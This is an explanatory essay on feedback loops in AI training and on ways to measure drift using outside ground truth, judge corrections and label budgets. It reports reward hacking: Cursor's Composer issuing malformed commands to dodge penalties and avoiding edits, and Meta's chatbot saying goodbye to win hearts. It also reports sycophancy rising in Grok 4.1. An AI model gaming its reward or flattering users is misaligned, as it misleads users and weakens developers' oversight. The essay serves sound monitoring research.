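A stranger habit spread through several generations of OpenAI's models. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem especially alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became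 much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and both users and staff noticed.

This time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, called Nerdy, had instructions to be playful with language. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

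OpenAI then looked at answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Training had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as the words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions.

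OpenAI describes a loop that would explain the spread. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also revealed other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

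OpenAI measured the word counts, the reward's bias and the creatures in the fine-tuning data, but the loop that connects them is an inference. OpenAI did not isolate how much of the increase came from reused answers. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, which suggests that it picked them up from data. But its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice with the same rewards and remove the creature examples from only one run. Instead, it dropped the reward and filtered the data at the same time, which is a sensible repair but can't show which mattered more.

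OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and the words appeared less often in GPT-5.4's answers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, against using them.

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. The two-item model of user selection may explain why no such signal appeared. If a word occurs in one answer per thousand, and answers containing it win 60% of comparisons with answers that don't, its share grows by about a fifth per round and almost triples in six rounds. Even so, the sixth model would win only 50.02% of comparisons with the original. An overall preference score would either miss the change or show it as a tiny improvement.

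### Training on heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can mark a reply with a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts as a reward. They chose hearts partly because giving more of them on the first day correlated with being active in the second week, more strongly than giving thumbs-up ratings did. The correlation may arise because people who already like a product give more hearts.

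Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million replies from live conversations and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart, given the reply and up to ten turns of conversation before it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. However, none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts.

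Next, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. All three also had a KL penalty and rewards for helpfulness and safety based on trained annotators' judgements. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
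| Change in hearts in the live test | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts was real but small in absolute terms. With the aggressive version, hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. With the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval for the increase was roughly 1% to 19%.

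The last row shows how training exploited a flaw in the signal. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have received one. The trained chatbots became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes answered unclear messages by saying goodbye repeatedly. The researchers saw no such repetition when they read the moderate version's replies, and they recorded no visible reward hacking, even though its use of "bye" had already almost tripled.

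Han and colleagues summarise the result as up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with 28% more hearts also had the largest drop in helpfulness, which they put at 16%. Only differences between reward scores are meaningful, so the drop of 0.25 is more informative than the percentage. It implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is just under 52%, so the claim that helpfulness was maintained is fair only for that version.

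The aggressive version would have won a live test that counted only hearts. The evidence against it came from a helpfulness score based on annotators' judgements and from people reading the replies. The study covers one round of training and does not report whether users of the new versions stayed longer or got better help. The researchers also did not collect hearts from the new versions and train again, so it is unknown whether the goodbyes would have become more common or whether users would have stopped giving them hearts.

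### Similar reports from later releases

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company describes optimising the model's style and personality with other AI models as judges. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred it to its predecessor 64.78% of the time. It also took first place on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes, where Grok 4 had been 33rd.

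xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out the same day and includes a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering, and 23% when it didn't. On a test of lying under pressure, the rate rose from 43% to 49% and 46%. In the same document, xAI writes that training the model to be less sycophantic reduces its sycophancy. That may be true of the training step itself, but the finished model was still more sycophantic than the one it replaced. xAI doesn't explain the increase, and the judges may or may not have caused it. What the two documents do show is a large gain in user preference alongside a worse result on questions with known answers.

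In March 2026, the makers of Cursor, a tool for programmers, described a much faster loop. Their coding model, Composer, trains on its users' reactions, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that a new version can go live as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. At first, the system discarded examples in which the model issued a malformed command, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until monitoring caught the problem.

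Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because people who need working code will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. In the two flaws, the reward did not capture what users wanted. Still, programmers can run the code they get, so they have a firmer basis for objecting than someone who asked for marriage advice.

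Some entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* may reflect a related problem. On 3 March 2026, the company wrote that problems with tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". Thirteen days later, it updated the same model to cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases might well raise engagement, but OpenAI doesn't say why the model used them.

### Comparison with the experiments

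At Meta, the reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained versions, and real hearts rose too. If hearts are the gold standard, this differs from the experiments with a gold reward model, where optimisation raised the proxy reward while the gold reward fell. Similarly, users in the A/B tests liked the GPT-4o update. The reward models seem to have predicted approval well enough, but approval was a poor measure of whether the answers were good. These cases are therefore closer to the experiments in which people approved wrong answers or simulated users rewarded harmful advice.

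The choice of signal also affected which way the models drifted. Hearts often mark the end of a conversation, and training on them produced a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. HH stood out partly because people came back to it daily, and OpenAI's testers found it too eager to keep the conversation going. Users approved of both changes, so training on what users like can push a model toward either ending conversations or prolonging them.

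None of these cases shows model collapse. The goblin case is closest to the retraining experiments, since model-written answers probably passed the habit from one generation to the next. But in that case a reward made a rare word common, whereas sampling without selection tends to make rare words disappear.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to show how a chatbot can harm a small group while its average rating rises. ChatGPT has so many users that even a tiny percentage matters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused those symptoms. But even if everyone in that group came to dislike the model, the change would be too small to notice in most A/B tests.

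The records also don't show whether users' tastes had moved towards the model's output, as in the theory of co-evolving preferences. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users said it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Months with GPT-4o may have taught people to expect warmth, or they may always have wanted it, and ratings collected after the change are consistent with both.

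### Why a word is easier to count than advice

A program can search millions of answers for "goblin" in minutes at almost no cost. Two people who run the same search will get the same number, and anyone with the old answers can repeat it years later. If the word appears in one answer in a thousand and its rate then rises by 175%, the increase OpenAI found, about 10,000 answers from each version are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

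Now suppose that 1% of conversations are about a quarrel, and that the new model sides with the user in 60% of them, up from 50% for the old one. Reviewers must find these conversations and judge each reply. If they are right 80% of the time, they will record rates of 50% and 56%, so the measured change will be 6 percentage points instead of 10. To have the same chance of detecting the change, they would need to judge replies about roughly 1,100 quarrels per version, which means sorting through about 110,000 conversations for each. They would also have to agree on what counts as siding with the user, and on when the user deserves it.

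That calculation assumes random errors, but a persuasive answer can mislead both users and reviewers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Such validation also increased people's trust in the model. A user who gets worse advice may therefore rate it more highly, and the ratings leave out other people it harms, such as a friend who gets no apology.

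Even the goblins might have gone unnoticed for longer if a researcher had not happened to ask for a count. A word is about the simplest thing a developer can look for, but OpenAI didn't have this one on any list of faults. Other habits, such as Meta's goodbyes and Composer's missing edits, are harder to look for than a single word, but a program can count them once someone has thought of them. In June 2025, for instance, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week of deploying it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The company had no equivalent counter for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update six weeks earlier.

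## Detecting drift with outside ground truth

A reader can check whether an answer contains the word "goblin" from the text alone, but its correctness depends on facts outside the training record. No analysis of that record can therefore determine whether an answer is correct without a further assumption.

### Two worlds with identical records

The earlier majority-vote example, in which accuracy could rise or fall with the same rewards, extends to a whole set of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the model starts by giving one answer to each question in 60% of its samples and the other in 40%, and ends by always giving the majority answer. If the majority answer is always right, accuracy rises from 60% to 100%. If it is always wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The votes, rewards, entropy and KL divergence are the same in both cases, because they depend only on what the model writes.

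User ratings may not distinguish the two worlds either. Users could approve of the majority answer 70% of the time in both, because in the first they recognise a correct answer and in the second they mistake a plausible wrong answer for a correct one, as many raters did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

Any monitoring program that reads only these records must give the same estimate of accuracy in both worlds. After training, the true accuracy is 100% in one world and 0% in the other, so the estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in at least one of them. A longer record or a more sophisticated statistic doesn't help, because the program's input is still the same in both worlds.

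Knowing how often a judge is right limits the possible error in its scores but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a model judge agrees with the truth on 85% of answers and passes 75% of them. If all its mistakes are wrong answers that it passed, the true accuracy is 60%. If they are all correct answers that it rejected, the true accuracy is 90%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the score from a judge with agreement rate *r* can be off by 1 − *r* in either direction. Without further assumptions, the judge can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 30 percentage points here.

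Internal signals become useful once an assumption rules out one of the worlds. If earlier labels show that the majority answer is right on 80% of questions of a certain kind, agreement is evidence of accuracy on similar questions. But that 80% figure came from outside ground truth and may no longer hold after the model changes.

Other assumptions concern the questions. If a developer knows that at most 5 of 100 unrelated problems have the answer 0, then a model that answers 0 to all of them is right on at most 5%. Likewise, if a model claims both that Lima is larger than Quito and that Quito is larger than Lima, at least one claim is wrong. Such checks can prove a minimum number of errors, but a perfectly consistent model may still be wrong every time. An entropy alarm relies on the assumption that falling entropy means lost variety, which was false in the retraining run that set off the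 alarm and then recovered.

### References from outside the loop

The simplest outside reference is a set of human-written text or questions that developers freeze before the loop begins and keep out of training. Developers need to score rare cases separately, but a random sample usually contains too few of them for a precise score. If 1% of 10,000 questions concern rare diseases and the model gets 80% of those right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Deliberately collecting 1,500 such questions reduces the margin to about 2 points. A frozen set cannot test knowledge of later events or new kinds of request, and it loses its value if its questions leak into the training data.

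Fresh labels from experts can cover whatever users ask now. The experts should grade without knowing which version wrote each answer, and they should grade old answers alongside new ones. If a panel passes 60% of one version's answers in January and 57% of the next version's in June, either the model or the panel's standards may have changed. Regrading the January answers in June would help separate the two explanations. Experts may also notice faults that nobody had listed, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o.

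But keeping a panel together is difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, warns that different evaluators would produce different numbers. It adds that the organisation loses access to the original experts, so extending the test to newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study. Storing old answers lets a new panel grade both versions from scratch.

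Later outcomes can expose errors that every expert accepted at the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models a snapshot of the research literature frozen at 2025 and compared their proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models often proposed the same tasks and methods as researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. The study added a blinded expert review to check whether the models had found good ideas that researchers overlooked. In that review, proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

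This kind of check takes months or years, and the outcomes are independent only if the model did not influence them. If researchers start choosing projects with the help of the same models, the match between proposals and papers will rise even if the models' judgement stays the same. The earlier hospital examples have the same weakness, because doctors acted on the predictions and this changed who survived.

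A company can find out whether a model has changed its users by keeping a random group away from it and comparing the two groups. In the two-item example of changing tastes, users picked item A 60% of the time at the start and 13% of the time after ten rounds. An unexposed group would still pick it 60% of the time, and the gap would reveal the change even though exposed users were almost perfectly satisfied. Random assignment matters because people who choose to avoid a chatbot may have had different tastes all along. The comparison will understate the effect if the unexposed group talks to exposed users, reads text the model wrote or switches to a similar product.

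Running code or checking a formal proof avoids these problems with people, but it tests only what someone specified. Code can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs, and a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Developers can catch some of these faults by asking programmers who haven't seen the model's code to write new tests, or by asking mathematicians to compare the formal statement with the original question.

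### Detecting drift that predictions cause

Most drift detection methods check only whether the data have changed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. To test whether a model's predictions caused the change, it deliberately alters the predictions and checks whether the data change in response.

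In the default experiment, each case has one feature between −1 and 1 and belongs to one of two classes. The method works as follows:

1. Predict one class for every case below zero and the other class for every case above it, regardless of the true classes.
2. Swap the two predictions after 1,000 cases, and keep swapping them every 1,000 cases.
3. Within each block, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100 to see which kinds of case became more or less common.
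4. After 100,000 cases, test whether kinds of case that received correct predictions grew at a different rate from those that received incorrect ones.

In the main simulations, a correct prediction makes similar cases more common. The fourth step can detect this because the growth moves back and forth with the swaps. An outside trend, such as an ageing population, is unlikely to follow the schedule of the swaps.

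Longer blocks made detection more reliable because they gave each feedback loop more time to develop. When the predictions had no influence, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment, although the significance threshold was 1%. The researchers consider these rates promising, but a developer would want to repeat a positive result before acting on it. The researchers had to simulate the influence, even in tests on real datasets, because they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected such drift.

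The method requires arbitrary predictions for some real cases. To limit this, the developer can send only a share of cases to the checkerboard, but detection weakens as that share shrinks. Arbitrary predictions may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for patients in intensive care. A detection also shows only that the predictions influence the data, so developers need other evidence to decide whether the influence is harmful.

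### Correcting a judge's score

Developers can reduce the cost of outside checks by having people grade a few answers and a model judge grade the rest. Let *a* be the true accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that the judge passes, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

judge's score = s·a + f·(1 − a),

and solving for the accuracy gives

a = (judge's score − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. It works only with the right values of *s* and *f*, and these can change when the model's style changes. Suppose that a new version gets fewer answers right but writes its wrong answers more persuasively:

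| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Right answers that the judge passes | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 30% | 50% |
| Judge's score | 66% | 72% |
| Accuracy corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy corrected with refreshed error rates | 60% | 55% |

The judge's raw score suggests an improvement of 6 percentage points, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an apparent improvement of 10. Only correcting it with the refreshed error rates shows the fall of 5 points.

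Such a change in the judge is plausible if the model drifts towards text that is familiar to the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared the verdicts of eight older models with people's choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4's verdict matched their choice 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other chatbot's.

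Most of the judge models whose perplexity the researchers could measure favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. This was usually true whether or not the judge had written the answer. A model that trains on its own output, or is optimised against a related judge, may therefore start to write more predictable text and receive better ratings for it. The researchers did not retrain any model to test this, and they couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4.

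Updating the error rates requires new human labels, and using those labels directly can give a more precise estimate than the formula does. Suppose experts grade 200 random answers from the new version. Estimating *s* and *f* from those labels and applying the formula gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, while the share of the 200 answers that the experts passed has a standard error of 3.5 points. The formula is less precise because it divides by *s* − *f*, which magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

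*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. Its basic estimate is

(average judge label on many answers) + (average of human label minus judge label on the few answers that have both).

Suppose the judge passes 72% of 10,000 answers. Among the 200 that experts also graded, the judge passes 144 and the experts pass 110, so the average difference is −0.17 and the estimate is 0.72 − 0.17 = 0.55. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, but in this example the judge disagrees with the experts so often that the estimate is slightly less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone.

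A refined version therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, about 0.48 here, and uses the judge only to correct for luck in choosing the small sample. If the judge passed 75% of the 200 answers but 72% of the 10,000, the 200 were probably a little better than average, so the method would lower the experts' figure by 0.48 × 3, or about 1.4 percentage points.

### How many labels a judge can save

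The possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with random sampling, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make human labels worth more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

times their number. In the example above, the factor is 1.63 for the old version and 1.24 for the new one. The new style therefore does two kinds of damage: it raises the judge's score and makes each of the judge's labels less informative.

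Their main theorem concerns a judge that is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so it can at most double the value of the human labels, even if it grades millions of answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. If the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones, it multiplies the value of the human labels by 1.8. A judge that marks every answer correct also makes 100 mistakes, but it saves no human labels.

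A weak judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose developers use a judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the answer key, and 80 of them are correct. A perfect model would match the key on 80 questions, while a model that gets the same 80 right but repeats ten of the judge's mistakes would match it on 90. A developer who relied on this key would see a model's score rise as it picked up the judge's mistakes.

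Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the strongest judges graded a much weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

The theorem allows larger savings when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum saving factor rises from two to four. But a better judge does not guarantee a large saving. In the worked example, the judge grades 72% of the new version's answers correctly while the model gets only 55% right, yet the saving factor is 1.24.

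Several methods from 2026 try to get more out of a small set of human labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a required limit while allowing for uncertainty about the judge. If the judge flags a share *t* of bad answers and a share *u* of good ones, a model exactly at the limit α would have

u + (t − u)·α

of its answers flagged. To be certified, the model must come in below this figure by a margin that accounts for random error in both the judge's score and the estimates of *t* and *u*. The margin is set so that a model at or above the limit has at most a chosen chance, such as 5%, of passing.

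For example, suppose the limit is a 25% failure rate, and there are 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, it would flag 30% of the answers from a model at the limit. If we knew the judge's error rates exactly, the model would pass if the judge flagged fewer than about 29% of its answers. Estimating those rates from 100 human labels, of which 25 are failures, lowers the cutoff to about 25% of answers flagged, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 19%. A test on the human labels alone would require an observed failure rate below about 18%, so the 10,000 judge labels add little here.

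Feng and colleagues acknowledge that prediction-powered methods can detect more good models with the same labels, but their own method has the advantage of reporting the judge's error rates, which can reveal drift. In the worked example, a rise in wrong passes from 30% to 50% would itself be a reason to look more closely at the new style.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. The method restricts the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, which adds a small bias but reduces random error. Mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. When answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence, it fell by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If the error comes mostly from sampling, these gains are equivalent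 to having roughly 10% and 40% more human labels.

Both methods assume that the human labels and the judge labels are for answers from the same model. A developer who combines last month's human labels with this month's judge labels repeats the mistake in the table with either method.

### Research proposals and the limits of expert labels

Even experts find some work hard to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. A language model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them. At first, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53%, barely above chance.

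The team then had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Keeping only revised judgements made with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. The team also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an expert would match the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time. The pairs are easier than a random selection, so 77% is probably too high for ordinary proposals.

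The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of pairs, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% could be luck, because the paper compares 19 models. If all of them had guessed independently, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one would score above that range. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when the researchers let it reason for longer, which is some evidence of real ability.

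Models also changed their stated preference by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Such a judge would be a poor monitor of drift. If it passed 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, a five-point fall in the share of good proposals would lower its overall pass rate by only one point.

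Expert judgements of this kind take a lot of time. Four researchers graded the proposals for each of 45 prompts. For every five prompts, each researcher spent an hour and a half grading and another hour in discussion. That comes to about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly one hour for each pair in the final test.

### How many labels are enough

Showing a judge the true answers to 1% of maths problems kept one training run nearly stable, but measuring a small change in quality takes many more labels. The figures below assume a 5% significance level, and the first two give an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

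| Question | Human labels required |
|---|---|
| Has accuracy fallen from 60% to 55%, using different prompts for each version? | About 1,530 per version |
| The same fall, using the same prompts for both versions, if 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right | About 470 per version |
| Does a fault occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers? | About 3,000, with no faults found |

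Testing both versions on the same prompts removes much of the chance that one scores higher because it got easier questions. This helps most when the two versions get mostly the same prompts right and wrong. Using a judge like the one in the worked example also reduces the first figure, to about 940 labels for the old version and 1,230 for the new one.

The last figure follows from the chance of seeing no faults. If a fault occurs in exactly 1 in 1,000 answers, 3,000 random answers will all be clean about 5% of the time. A developer who finds no faults can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean answers, so developers need a larger sample to approve good models reliably.

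Labels are most expensive in fields where errors matter most. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists. At $500 an hour and ten minutes per answer, 1,530 labels for a single model version would take 255 hours and cost $127,500. A company that releases a new version every few hours could not check each one this way, but it could check a sample of versions and any that behave unusually.

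Choosing which answers people label can reduce the cost. To estimate how closely a judge's scores match human scores, Unell and colleagues draw 20 random subsets of answers and pick the one in which the judge's correlation with other models is closest to its correlation with them across the full set. People then label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this method required 32.5% fewer labels than random selection, and in one medical example it saved $1,041.67.

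The saving applies to checking a judge, not to measuring a model's accuracy directly. It also depends on whether the judge's disagreements with other models resemble its disagreements with people. If all the models share a blind spot, their scores cannot be used to find the answers that would reveal it. Adding some randomly chosen answers would protect against this but reduce the saving.

### When people and labels are influenced too

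Outside labels are useful only if they are independent of the model, and a record marked "human" may not be. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined a text-summarisation task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. The researchers trained a classifier to tell summaries known to be written by people from those written by a language model. They combined its results with records of workers' keystrokes and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the new summaries.

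A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30% when workers received no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The machine-assisted summaries were good but very similar to each other, so a quality check alone might accept them while the dataset lost variety. Workers who were asked not to use the models wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords, so preventing model use can also lower quality.

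Both studies are from 2023 and cover one kind of writing task, so they don't show how many workers use chatbots to grade answers today. But even a modest share could hide the fall in the worked example. Suppose that workers secretly copy the judge's verdict for 30% of their labels and grade the rest correctly. Their labels for the new version would then give an accuracy of

0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 72% = 60.1%.

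That is almost exactly the old version's true accuracy, so the fall would disappear if the old version had clean labels. If workers had copied the judge at the same rate for both versions, the labels would show a fall of 1.7 percentage points instead of 5.

Sometimes researchers knowingly use a model to extend a small set of human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. The paper describes this as a weakness because most of its agreement figures measure how well a judge matches another model. Recording the source of each label would let later users check whether the results hold on the 15 human-scored cases.

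Human text can also move towards a model's style without any copying, if people read a lot of model-written text and adopt its habits. In the three-colour language, a model that writes red 80% of the time has a perplexity of 5.0 on text that uses the colours equally. If people start writing red 60% of the time and the other colours 20% each, the model's perplexity on their new text falls to 2.9, so its score improves even though the model has not changed. Comparing its scores on old and new human text would reveal the difference, though language also changes for reasons unrelated to models.

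Opinions are harder to protect, because even a careful rater may not notice the influence. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants saw their own conflicts differently after one conversation with a sycophantic model. If those people later graded advice about quarrels, their labels might favour the sycophancy that a test is meant to find. The experiments used conversations, so they don't measure the effect of writing assistants that suggest wording as people type. Developers could test for either kind of influence by randomly assigning some raters to use the model before grading and others to grade first, then comparing their labels on the same answers. This would measure only the effect of recent use, because years of using chatbots may already have influenced raters in both groups.
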